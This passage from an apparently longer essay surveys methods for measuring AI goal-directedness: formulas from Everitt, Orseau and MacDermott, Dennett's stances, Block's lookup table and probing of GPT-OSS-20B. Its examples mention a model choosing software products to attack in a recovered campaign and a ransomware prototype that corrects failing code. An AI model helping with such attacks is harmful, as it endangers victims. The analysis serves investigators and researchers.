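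An investigator can separate the possible explanations for a failure by testing each ability on its own. For example, the investigator can show the model a notice and tell it to get the answer by email. If the model cannot write a sensible request, inability explains the failure. If it writes a good request every time but never wrote one during the campaign, something other than inability must explain the failure.

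Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, made a measurement out of this idea. They define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". Their formula is:

GD = (A − B) / (C − B)

A is the average score the system achieves on a task. B is the average score of a policy that picks actions at random. C is the highest average score that any policy with the same relevant abilities could achieve. A system that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, even if those abilities are poor, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. A score below 0 means the system does worse than chance, and a score above 1 means the experimenters have underestimated its abilities.

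The formula can give both versions of the mailing pipeline the same score. Suppose that in the second run, random choices from the menu would bring in 10 replies, and the best use of the model's abilities with that menu would bring in 20. The menu version recorded 18, so it scores (18 − 10) / (20 − 10), or 0.8. Suppose also that random use of the open version's tools would bring in none, and full use of the model's abilities would bring in all 60. The open version recorded 48, so it also scores 0.8. On these figures, the model uses the same share of its abilities in both versions, and the gap between 22 and 78 percent comes from the menu.

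The fixed version of the script scores 1 if it does better than chance, because it can do only one thing and so already follows the best policy within its abilities. Everitt and colleagues designed the formula for language models, which often have abilities that they don't use. The formula corrects for inability, but it cannot replace the disturbance test, because it can give the top score to a system that has no other way to act.

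### What Everitt and colleagues found

Everitt and colleagues tested language models in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement contained random error. There were four main tasks:

- **Information gathering:** Build the highest possible tower from two blocks, using the measurements to choose them.
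- **Cognitive effort:** Given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers as close in height as possible.
- **Plan and execute:** Work out the same division and build it, while 20 percent of actions change at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes appear.
- **Combined task:** Do all of this without being told the heights.

To estimate C for the information-gathering task, they first asked each model to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. If a model's own towers were shorter than the simulated ones, the model had not used its full ability to measure.

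The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models: Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash; OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o; and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but both seemed to fall slightly short when they had to gather information.

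The shortfall often came from measuring too little. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and built a poor tower anyway.

High ability did not guarantee a high score. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a given arrangement when that was their only task, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the arrangement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash also made mistakes on the longer task, but they scored very high because they built about as well as their separate tests predicted.

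Everitt and colleagues also tested persistence directly. A tower of 15 blocks fell down partway through, and the model could rebuild it or give up. The models' persistence roughly matched their scores on the main tasks, except for the Gemini models. The models also ranked much the same across the four tasks, which is some evidence that the formula measures a stable trait. But all the tasks involved blocks, and Everitt and colleagues would like to see hundreds of tasks in dozens of fields.

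Gemini 2.0 Flash did better at gathering information when the researchers told it to "really go for it", and worse when they told it that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it performed far below what its abilities allowed. So some of what an investigator measures in a campaign may come from the wording of the operator's prompt.

A model with a low score may still be pursuing a goal, because the formula covers only the goal in the prompt, and training may have given the model other aims, such as keeping its answers short. A model that stops measuring early could be pursuing brevity effectively. The method also assumes that a small task demands less goal-directedness than a large one, and that the model understands how the small tasks fit together. Everitt and colleagues checked the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, although some tasks needed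 a hint that the first idea might not be the best.

These scores come from models that companies have since replaced several times, so they are a poor guide to how a model behaved in a 2026 campaign. The models also had little software around them. Arghal and colleagues' 2026 grid experiment is more recent, but it tested only one model on a simple task. An investigator who wants a figure for a particular pipeline will have to measure that pipeline.

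### Narrow tests and scripts with many branches

The disturbance test can fail to distinguish a script from a planner if the conditions hardly vary. All three versions of the mailing pipeline recorded 60 replies when people used email, and another thousand runs under the same conditions would not have shown a difference between them. Several of the models that Everitt and colleagues tested seemed fully goal-directed when they only had to divide the blocks on paper, but fell short once they had to measure or build.

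A test can also be too easy if the script's builder anticipated the change. Suppose the builder of the fixed version adds a rule that sends a standard request for a copy by email whenever a notice arrives from the web form. This script might record 48 replies after the change, as many as the open version. The builder could add more rules for voicemail, full inboxes and public holidays, each of which would handle another disturbance.

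Combined disturbances are harder for a script to handle. If twenty conditions can each be normal or disturbed, there are more than a million combinations, too many for a builder to write a separate branch for each. However, a script can handle many combinations if its rules work independently, so the most revealing combinations are those in which one rule interferes with another. For example, a rule that pauses all mail on public holidays might delay the request for a copy until after the form has deleted the answer. Disturbances that began after the builder finished writing the script are also useful, since the builder is less likely to have planned for them.

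If the script passes all of these tests too, then on a strict behavioural account it is correct to say that it is pursuing replies. Nagel wanted an account that covered inanimate systems, and he would have had no reason to exclude this one. Others will say that the builder did the pursuing in advance, by imagining each obstacle and scripting a way around it. Ned Block's imagined machine, which looks up every response in an enormous table, is the extreme case of such a system. More behavioural tests can't settle this disagreement, because both sides expect the script to pass them.

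### Disturbances in finished campaigns

Investigators who cannot rerun a campaign can still look for disturbances they did not cause, such as a server failure or a changed password. Biologists have done the same. Teschner watched wasps that dig on sandy slopes, where prey often slides away from the burrow. One wasp lost her caterpillar this way six times. On the seventh attempt, she held it in a new position, braked it with her legs and got it into the burrow.

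In the session that Unit 42 recovered, the model failed with one software product and switched to a second. The switch alone doesn't show that the model was adjusting to failure, because a script with a list of products would also have moved on to the next one. The model failed with the second product too, so an investigator can't compare success rates before and after the switch. The model also wrote a comparison of products before switching, which is better evidence of adjustment.

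Whether the Ransomware 3.0 prototype passes this test depends on which end is being tested. It persists in trying to get code to run, because the model corrects code that fails. But the design has no way to register payment, so the prototype would behave the same if every victim refused to pay. It is therefore not pursuing payment, although anyone who used it for extortion would be.

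## Testing prediction: does describing the system as wanting something help?

The disturbance test requires an investigator to interfere with a system or find an accidental disturbance in its record, while a prediction test needs only a description of the system and a log to check it against. On Daniel Dennett's view, a system has a goal if attributing that goal to it lets us make predictions we couldn't get from a simpler description.

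### Three stances

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) sets out three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. Someone who takes the physical stance works out what the thing is made of and applies the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting how a hot burner will affect a pot. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will work as its makers intended. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at it, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The design stance fails if the clock is broken or filled with liquid helium, and then only physics will help.

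The intentional stance takes a little more work. The observer treats the thing as a rational agent and works out which beliefs it ought to have, given its situation, and which desires it ought to have, given its purpose. The observer then predicts that it will do whatever serves those desires if those beliefs are true. A player facing a chess computer might reason that it won't take the knight because it knows it would then lose a rook. This reasoning rarely identifies a single move, but it can reduce a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen.

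The strategy works a little on almost anything. An electrician once explained to Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one. Dennett even tries the strategy on the lectern in front of him, supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everybody knew that already, and Dennett had picked the beliefs and desires to fit.

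An investigator with the log of a finished campaign can easily make the same mistake, because some desires will always fit what has already happened. One safeguard is to read only the first half of the log and write down what each description predicts for the second half before reading it.

### When a pattern is real

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than listing the data bit by bit, whether or not anyone has found that description. He illustrates this with several frames of 900 dots, each made by repeating ten black dots and ten white ones and then adding some random errors. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending "ten black, ten white, and so on" with a list of exceptions takes fewer, unless there are so many errors that the list makes the message just as long.

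He then applies this to behaviour, using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule about their neighbours. The rule is enough to predict every cell perfectly. A chess computer could in principle be built out of these cells, although it would need trillions of them. To predict its next move, someone who knew only the rule would have to follow all those cells through a few hundred thousand steps. Anyone who recognized that the cells were playing chess could instead work out White's best move. This second method is riskier, since the program may play badly, but it takes so much less work that hardly anyone would use the first.

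Physical predictions are more reliable than design predictions, which are more reliable than intentional ones, but the more reliable predictions take more calculation. So whether it helps to say that a pipeline wants something depends on which other descriptions are available and how much work they take to use.

### A short script and its code

Anyone who has read the code for the fixed version of the mailing pipeline can predict what it will do after the 200th address. Saying that the pipeline wants replies adds no correct prediction about order or timing, and it suggests some false ones, such as that the pipeline will try something new after 200 messages have gone unanswered. The design stance takes less effort and is more accurate here.

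An investigator without the code would still gain little by describing the script as wanting something. The log would show the same sequence for every address, and the investigator could state the rule in one sentence. Describing the operator as wanting replies does help, because the investigator can then predict that the operator will rewrite the script if nobody answers.

Long scripts are less clear-cut. If a builder has written hundreds of branches for different obstacles, it may be quicker to predict what the script will do by asking what would get replies than by reading the branches. Dennett can then accept that the goal is a real pattern, even though the code gives more exact predictions. He would say the pattern is still real even if a patient engineer reads the code instead.

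### When a model fills in the steps

When a program uses a language model, a reader can't predict everything it will do from the code. In the fixed version, only the wording of the messages is unpredictable. In the menu version, the reader can tell that one of four steps will follow a silence, but not which one. In the open version, the reader can tell little more than that the program will run whatever tool the model calls.

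Someone with the model's weights, the exact input and the same random numbers could, in principle, rerun the model and get the same choice. Nobody can work out the choice by reading the weights, as they could by reading a short script. Rerunning the model is also a poor substitute for understanding it, because replaying a choice doesn't show which changes to the input would have left the choice the same. Dennett makes a similar point about imagined Martians who can calculate every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares. They miss something real unless they also see that countless other movements would have placed the same order.

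"It wants replies" has to be compared with other simple descriptions, though, and the strongest alternative is usually a habit. The model might send a reminder after the first silence and close the address after the second. If this habit predicts the log as well as the goal does, the goal adds nothing to the prediction. The two descriptions predict different steps when, for example, the record shows that someone is on leave until Monday and a reminder on Friday would be wasted.

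To apply Dennett's criterion to the mailing pipeline, suppose the menu has only two steps, follow up and move on, and the model makes 1,000 choices, about half of them each way. Listing the choices one by one takes 1,000 bits. If the description "it picks the step that is better for getting replies" is right 800 times and the exceptions are scattered at random, an efficient code needs about 722 bits, plus the length of the description. The pattern therefore counts as real, though it is noisy.

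"It follows its instructions" may predict the same choices. The two descriptions make different predictions only if the instructions change. If the operator told the model to collect complaints instead and its choices changed to match, any description covering both periods would have to include the instructions. Prediction alone doesn't settle where the goal is located.

### Weighing an agent against a device

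*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this comparison between descriptions into a calculation. It calls a system a device if the best way to describe it is as a set of reactions to inputs, and an agent if the best way is to name what it is trying to achieve. A thermostat is on the border, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network, which picks moves in the board game Go, is much simpler to describe as an agent. Described as a device, it is an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" takes four words. The network can play well without looking ahead, so the intentional stance can suit a system very well even if the system only reacts to inputs.

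The calculation starts with many possible devices and many possible agents, each with a weight fixed in advance. Every one of them gives some probability to the actions in the record. Before seeing the record, the observer treats "agent" and "device" as equally likely. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, then gives:

P(agent | record) = A / (A + D)

A is the weighted average of the probabilities that the agents give to the recorded actions, and D is the same average for the devices.

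Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle moving through a small maze with four coloured balloons. They described the triangle either as a device, which chooses each move according to what is in front of it and which way it last moved, or as an agent, which heads for one of the balloons by the best route, with occasional errors. The figures below are the negative natural logarithm of the probability each description gave to the triangle's moves, so a lower figure means a better prediction.

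| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Followed the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Changed balloons partway | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, narrowly |

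For the magenta balloon, the gap of 6.85 means that the moves are about 940 times more probable if an agent made them than if a device did. The slow trip to the blue balloon is also classified as an agent's, which is reassuring because a clumsy attacker still has a goal. Orseau and colleagues had to include agents that sometimes switch goals in order to recognize the change of balloons. Without them, the agent figure was 92.14, and a device would have been the better explanation.

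The result can mislead because the formula compares only the descriptions it is given. The random walk came out as 92 percent likely to be a device, but guessing each of the 100 moves at random from four directions would have scored 138.6, which is better than either description. Similarly, an observer might say that the wall-following triangle wants to avoid walls, but the experiment never tested that idea because the only goals available to the agents were the four balloons.

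For a short script, the device description can be the code itself. If the code gives every recorded step a probability of 1, and the investigator puts all the weight for devices on it, then D is 1. A can't exceed 1, so the probability of "agent" can't rise above one half. Orseau and colleagues say they leave the design stance aside, but their devices are closer to it than to physics, since a table of reactions describes what a system does, not what it is made of.

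In the session that Unit 42 recovered, a model compared ten product families and picked one to attack. Suppose an agent looking for weak targets had a one-half chance of making that choice, and a device picking at random had a one-tenth chance. The choice would then multiply the odds that the system was an agent rather than that device by five. But a script that ranked products by number of installations might almost certainly have made the same choice, and a single choice cannot rule out such a script.

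### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it has a particular goal than by guessing at random.

To calculate it, they first need to know how something with that goal would behave. A perfect agent would be a bad model, because plenty of systems pursue goals incompetently. So for each level of success that is possible, they take the policy that reaches this level and is otherwise as random as it can be. Entropy is a measure of randomness, which explains the name. They then find which of these policies best predicts the system's real choices, and subtract the score of a random guess:

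MEG_U(π) = max over q in Q_U of E_π [ Σ_D ( ln q(D | Pa_D) − ln(1 / |dom(D)|) ) ]

The symbols, with some of the letters simplified, mean the following:

- **U** is the utility function that stands for the supposed goal.
- **π** is the system's actual policy.
- **Q_U** is the set of maximum entropy policies for U, and **q** is any one of them. "Max over q" means taking the one that gives the highest result.
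- **D** is a decision, and **Σ_D** adds up the results for all the decisions.
- **Pa_D** is the information on which the decision depends, such as the record for an address.
- **q(D | Pa_D)** is the probability that q gives to the option the system takes, given that information.
- **|dom(D)|** is the number of options, so 1 / |dom(D)| is the probability that a random guess gives to each.
- **ln** is the natural logarithm.
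- **E_π** is the average over the situations that arise and the choices that the system makes in them when it follows π.

### The score for following up or moving on

In the earlier menu with two steps, suppose that half of the silent people have forgotten to answer, so following up is right, and the other half have left their jobs, so moving on is right. The record for each address shows which is the case. The utility function gives 1 for the right step and −1 for the wrong one. MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying these values by any nonzero number, or adding a constant to them, does not change the score.

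A random guess gives each step a probability of one half, and ln(1/2) is −0.69. Each maximum entropy policy picks the right step with some fixed probability r, given by

r = e^β / (e^β + e^(−β))

where e is the base of natural logarithms and β measures how strongly the policy follows the utility function. If β is 0, r is one half. If β is ln 2, r is 0.8, and as β grows without limit, r approaches 1.

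If the model always chooses correctly, the policy with r = 1 predicts its choices perfectly. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 per decision, the highest possible with two options.

If the model chooses correctly 80 percent of the time, the best predictor has r = 0.8. Its average logarithm is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50, so the score is −0.50 − (−0.69), about 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues get the same two figures for a mouse that goes left or right to find cheese. The score is also the reduction from the dot frames, converted from bits to nats. The 1,000 choices took 722 bits instead of 1,000, a reduction of 278 bits. At 0.693 nats per bit, that is about 193 nats, or 0.19 per choice.

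If we replace the model with a script that always follows up, the script is right half the time. A policy that picks the right step with probability r gives the script's choice a probability of r in half the cases and 1 − r in the others. The average log probability, ½ ln r + ½ ln(1 − r), is highest at r = ½, where it equals −0.69, so the score is 0.

Finally, suppose that everyone on the list has merely forgotten, so following up is always right. The policy with r = 1 now predicts the script perfectly, and the score rises to 0.69, although the code is the same.

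| What makes the choice | How often following up is right | How often the choice is right | Score per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that always chooses rightly | 50% | 100% | 0.69 |
| Model that usually chooses rightly | 50% | 80% | 0.19 |
| Script that always follows up | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Script that always follows up | 80% | 80% | 0.19 |
| Script that always follows up | 100% | 100% | 0.69 |

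A script can get the same score as a model that reads each record and sometimes gets it wrong. A high score is good evidence of a goal only if the log includes enough cases in which the usual step would have been a mistake. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on the situations that come up. They suggest that scoring a system after deliberate changes to its surroundings, as in a disturbance test, might help.

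### What the score leaves out

A model that always chose the wrong step would also score 0.69, because consistent failure is as predictable as consistent success. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could mark such cases, but an investigator should still check whether the choices helped or hurt the supposed goal. The highest possible score also depends on the number of options. With the original menu of four steps it is ln 4, or 1.39 per decision, so raw scores from different menus are not comparable. Unlike the formula of Everitt and colleagues, MEG does not adjust for weak abilities.

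The choice of goal can make the result meaningless. If goals can be about the system's own actions, any deterministic policy gets the highest score, because some utility function rewards exactly what it does. The script that always follows up would get the highest score for "wanting" to follow up. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues warn against scoring a language model on the text it returns. The supposed goal should be something beyond the system's own actions, such as receiving a reply.

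Reaching an easy goal is also little evidence of goal-directedness. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a windy grid world with a cliff by widening the target from one square to four. The best policy's score for the stated goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies could now succeed. When they had a program search for the utility function that fitted best, the scores stayed between 32 and 36. The policy always went to the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal predicted its behavior better than the stated one.

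Logs alone are generally not enough to test a finished campaign, which is the most serious limitation here. MacDermott and colleagues' method requires running other policies in the same environment to see what they would achieve. The mailing example avoids this by stating which step was right in each case. A real log seldom shows what would have happened if the model had taken the other option.

### Missing cheese, black holes and a second mouse

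Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any of this measures a property of the system. Some of their objections concern goals that no action can affect. If a maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good for finding cheese, so a mouse wandering at random looks the same as one that is searching. They conclude that, without further conditions, any agent counts as directed towards anything it cannot influence.

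MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that the score in such cases is 0. Rajcic and Søgaard answer that 0 is then also the highest score available, so every behaviour is equally goal-directed towards the missing cheese. This is true but is only a minor problem for the measure, because a score of 0 means that the choices provide no evidence of the goal, which is correct for all of them. Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it turns, and argue that the result depends on what "affecting" a goal means. But if every choice has the same utility, the only maximum entropy policy is the random one, and the formula again gives 0.

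Part of the objection still holds, however. A mouse may really be searching for cheese that isn't there, and a pipeline may keep writing to someone who has died. Dennett would attribute a desire and a false belief, but the score is 0. One solution is to judge the choices by the world as the system represents it, and Orseau and colleagues allow their agents an imperfect model of their environment. A simpler solution is to look at cases where the choice does make a difference. If the pipeline adjusts its messages to living people in ways that bring replies, it is reasonable to describe its messages to the dead person in the same way.

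Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how specifically to describe a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. Likewise, a pipeline's goal might be described as getting replies, replies by email, or replies from people in France. There is no general rule for choosing between such descriptions.

But two descriptions that differ in a way that matters will eventually predict different choices. If the pipeline ignores a list of Belgian addresses that would be just as likely to produce replies, "replies from people in France" is the better description. Dennett adds that the range of plausible descriptions narrows as a system becomes more complex. A simple thermostat could just as well be controlling the water level in a tank. If it can also detect shivering people, use geographical information and buy fuel, it becomes hard to describe it as controlling anything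 except the temperature of a room. Some vagueness will always remain, but investigators can accept it if the remaining descriptions would lead them to expect the same behaviour.

Adding a second mouse causes more technical problems. If each mouse watches the other while deciding where to go, their decisions depend on each other in a loop, which the diagrams behind MEG don't allow. A mouse that moves away from the cheese may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell, and the other has to guess which. Rajcic and Søgaard note that the methods for handling such cases soon need more computation than is feasible.

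In a pipeline, the log often removes part of the circularity. Models that exchange messages usually take turns, so each decision depends on earlier ones. An investigator can also treat the other participants as part of the environment and test how well a goal predicts one model's choices, given how the others behaved. This gives a usable answer for the campaign that took place, but the objection still applies to predicting what the model would do against a defender who had worked out its strategy.

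### Whether the score is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that a score measures only how a system relates to the framework used to describe it, and that people who look for intentional behaviour will find it.

They don't always find it, though. The triangle running in circles was classified as a device, and the script that always followed up scored 0 when conditions varied. Dennett makes a similar point about astrology, whose followers see patterns everywhere. People have got rich by selling those patterns to others, but nobody has by betting on them. People can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but that choice doesn't determine whether it predicts anything.

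A measurement can depend on a framework and still be a matter of fact. Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of agency must be relative to a frame of reference. Speed is relative in the same way. A passenger walking through a moving train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, and both are matters of fact. Similarly, two investigators who agree on the decisions, the options, the supposed goal and the conditions will calculate the same MEG.

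Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella differently. Both predict her well over the years, but they disagree about some crucial choices, and each dismisses their own failures as noise. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which of them has found her real beliefs. Similarly, one team could describe an attack campaign as seeking money and another could describe it as seeking secrets, and both could predict it well. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how far Dennett is committed to the reality of the patterns that such interpretations describe. Millhouse proposes a stricter criterion, on which a system really has a pattern if a short program can work out the interpretation. This would count against any interpretation that needs a new ad hoc explanation for every step.

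The case against a single true goal is stronger for language models than for chess computers. According to Arghal and colleagues, experiments on behaviour can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only if the observer sees everything and can design new environments, and the agent pursues the same goal perfectly in every one. They think agents built on language models are unlikely to meet these conditions.

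Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a pipeline's score always depends on how someone has described the pipeline. This doesn't make the score arbitrary, and they accept that such measures can be useful if people state their assumptions and apply them in suitable settings. For the menu version, an investigator could report that the supposed goal of getting replies scores 0.19 per choice between following up and moving on, in a log where each step was right half the time. The investigator could also name the simpler habits that predicted the choices less well.

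## Looking inside the script and the model for the goal

A prediction score depends only on what a system does. On the mechanistic account, it therefore leaves out the most important thing, an inner state that represents the goal and helps cause the system's choices. An investigator has to look inside the system to find such a state.

### Block's lookup table

The best-known argument for looking inside comes from the philosopher Ned Block, whose *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that can hold an hour's typed conversation as sensibly as a person. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. Block imagines a team of programmers who list every conversation in which the second speaker's replies make sense, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds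 the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second line. When the person answers, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on.

Block says that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every line. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. But he thinks a machine that engineers built with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence. Who wrote the list matters little, because looking up lines is such simple processing that the machine would be no smarter if the list had come about by cosmic accident.

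Block's argument is about intelligence, but it also applies to goals. One could imagine a table that lists, for every possible history of a mailing campaign, the step most likely to bring a reply. A pipeline that used this table would pass any disturbance test, even though it would choose each step only by matching the history to a row.

Block's own calculation suggests that nobody could build his machine. He takes an estimate of 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words, supposes that 10^15 of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences for an hour's conversation. That gives 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He argues that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute it. Dennett suggested changing the definition so that sensible answers count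 only if the system avoids a search that grows exponentially. Block answers that this concedes his point, since it sets a condition on what happens inside the system.

Other philosophers still defend the behavioural view. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of the nature of its linguistic behaviour, not because of its inner processes. The objection about the table's size also matters more to an investigator than to Block, because a real system that copes with almost anything people type can't be using a table of that kind. Its behaviour is therefore some evidence of how it works inside.

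For a narrow task, however, the table is easy to build. Suppose the menu version of the mailing pipeline gives the model twenty yes-or-no facts about each address, such as whether a reminder has gone out. The builder could run the model once on each of the 1,048,576 possible combinations and store which of the four steps it picked. Each answer takes two bits, so the whole table would take up only 256 kilobytes. If the model always gives the same answer to the same facts, nobody watching the pipeline choose its steps could tell whether it was calling the model or reading the table.

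### Reading a script

Inspecting a script for a goal means reading its code for a stored target, a test for success, and a loop that runs the test and uses the result to choose the next step. A thermostat has all three, but a script that backs up a computer every midnight may have none. The backup script would have all three if it also compared the copy with the original and repeated the job until they matched.

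The loop is the easiest part to overlook. The fixed version of the script never uses its reply count to choose a step, so finding a variable named "goal" next to the counter would not settle the matter. The operator could add a target of 60 replies and a final message giving the shortfall, and the script would still treat every address in the same way. It would be different if the script kept writing to new addresses until the count reached 60. The investigator could check this on a copy that sends no real mail, by changing 60 to 80 and feeding it invented replies. If the run gets longer, the stored number is helping to determine what the script does.

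Some scripts serve a goal that no line of code mentions. A script with a separate rule for each obstacle may count as pursuing replies on the behavioural account, but not on a strict mechanistic account, because only the builder had the idea that connected the rules. The same is true of the table copied from the menu version.

When a pipeline includes a model, the target is often a sentence in a stored prompt, as in the open version. Any comparison between that target and the results happens inside the model, so reading the code does not reveal it.

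### Probing a model

A language model processes text in layers, and the numbers it computes at each layer are its activations. The model satisfies the mechanistic account only if some of these activations encode the goal and influence the next action.

Researchers usually look for the encoding with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect one kind of information in a model's activations. For the mailing pipeline, they could run the model on thousands of records, save its activations, and train a probe to tell from these alone whether each person had replied.

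If the probe succeeds, the information is available in the activations, but the model may not be using it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such research, explains that later layers may never use what a probe finds, and that the probe may only be detecting something that tends to accompany the information. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe that seems to find grammatical categories but may only be recognizing particular words and inferring the category from them. The mailing probe might likewise be detecting the word "thanks".

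Probes can read information from a model's activations that the model barely uses. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) shows this in a small model trained on nested brackets, where each closing bracket has to match the last one still open. Probes could read the nesting depth, how far apart items were in the nested structure, and which open bracket came last. The model did its task almost as well after the researchers erased the depth and distance information, but its performance collapsed when they cut off its access to the last open bracket.

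Language models can also contain the right answer but give a different one. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) found that in 74 percent of trials where a model had answered wrongly, a probe could still detect the correct answer in the model's activations.

A probe can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied models that count the objects in a picture. Replacing certain activations changed a model's answer, even though probes could recover little about the count from them. For these reasons, researchers who want to know whether a model uses some information have to change its activations and see whether its behaviour changes. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), earlier experiments of this kind showed that a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much a model needed the information.

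### GPT-OSS-20B in a grid

For their grid experiment, Arghal and colleagues used GPT-OSS-20B, a language model whose weights OpenAI has published. The model received a text map showing the walls, its own position and the goal square, and chose one move at a time. The researchers made 300 grids, between 7 and 15 squares wide, ranging from open floors to mazes. They ran the model ten times on each grid and compared its moves with the shortest routes.

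The model did worse as the task got harder. Its share of optimal moves fell from 97 percent in the smallest grids to 79 percent in the largest, and from 100 percent in open grids to 67 percent in mazes. This is what we'd expect from a system pursuing the goal with limited ability.

The researchers then altered the grids without changing their difficulty, by reflecting them, rotating them by 90 degrees, swapping rows with columns, or exchanging the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference. This counts against the idea that the model simply favours one side of the map, although a bias that helped in some grids and hurt in others could cancel out over the whole set.

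Next, the researchers added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs. About 3 percent of its moves in these grids were not optimal, and three quarters of those went toward the key. In another set of grids, two equally short routes led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one. The model collected it in 67 percent of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grids without a key.

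Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress, as in many games. The instructions may have contributed too, since they explained at length that the model needed the key to open a door. The pull toward keys was weak, because the model reached the goal in 99 percent of the runs without a door. In either case, an investigator who saw only the detours might conclude that the model wanted keys.

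For the probes, the researchers saved the model's activations from just before and just after its written reasoning. One probe took these activations and a pair of coordinates, and predicted whether the square at those coordinates held a wall, open floor, the model or the goal. The researchers ran this probe on every square to draw the map that the activations seemed to encode.

The maps were imprecise. Before the model began reasoning, the probe identified about 75 percent of squares correctly. It usually recognized the goal square but often marked its neighbours as the goal too. Even in the largest grids, its best guess for the goal was less than two steps off on average. In one case where the main probe reached 76 percent, a simpler, linear probe reached only 39 percent, so the information was not stored in an easily readable form.

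After the model reasoned, the map's accuracy fell from 75 to 60 percent, while a different probe's accuracy at predicting the model's next move rose from 41.5 to 66.5 percent, against 25 percent by chance. Longer plans were easier to decode before reasoning, when the probe predicted the next five moves exactly in 7.3 percent of cases, against 0.1 percent by chance. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the activations from representing the grid broadly to representing the immediate choice of move.

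They also used the maps to reinterpret the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9 percent of its wrong moves would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate. These might be the moves of a system heading for the goal but wrong about where things were. The figure needs a baseline, though, because several directions are often equally good, so a random mistake would sometimes fit the map too. But of the moves that looked wrong on the decoded map, between 61 and 87 percent, depending on grid size, were right in the real grid, so the model evidently had information that the probe missed.

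Arghal and colleagues used patching, which means copying activations from one run into another, to test whether the model was using the information the probes had detected. They paired grids in which the goal or the model's position differed, so that the right move differed too. Copying a single layer's activations never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, but copying all layers' activations at once did. Replacing every layer's activations for the text of the map is close to giving the model a different map, so this result tells us little about where in the model the goal is. The researchers acknowledge that they have not shown a causal link between the representations and the behaviour.

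Encoding the goal's position is also different from trying to reach the goal, because a model instructed to avoid the goal square would need the same information. A more informative experiment would give the model the same grids with instructions to approach the goal and with instructions to avoid it, look for activations that differed between the two, and test whether changing those activations turned approach into avoidance.

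### A classifier for goal-directedness

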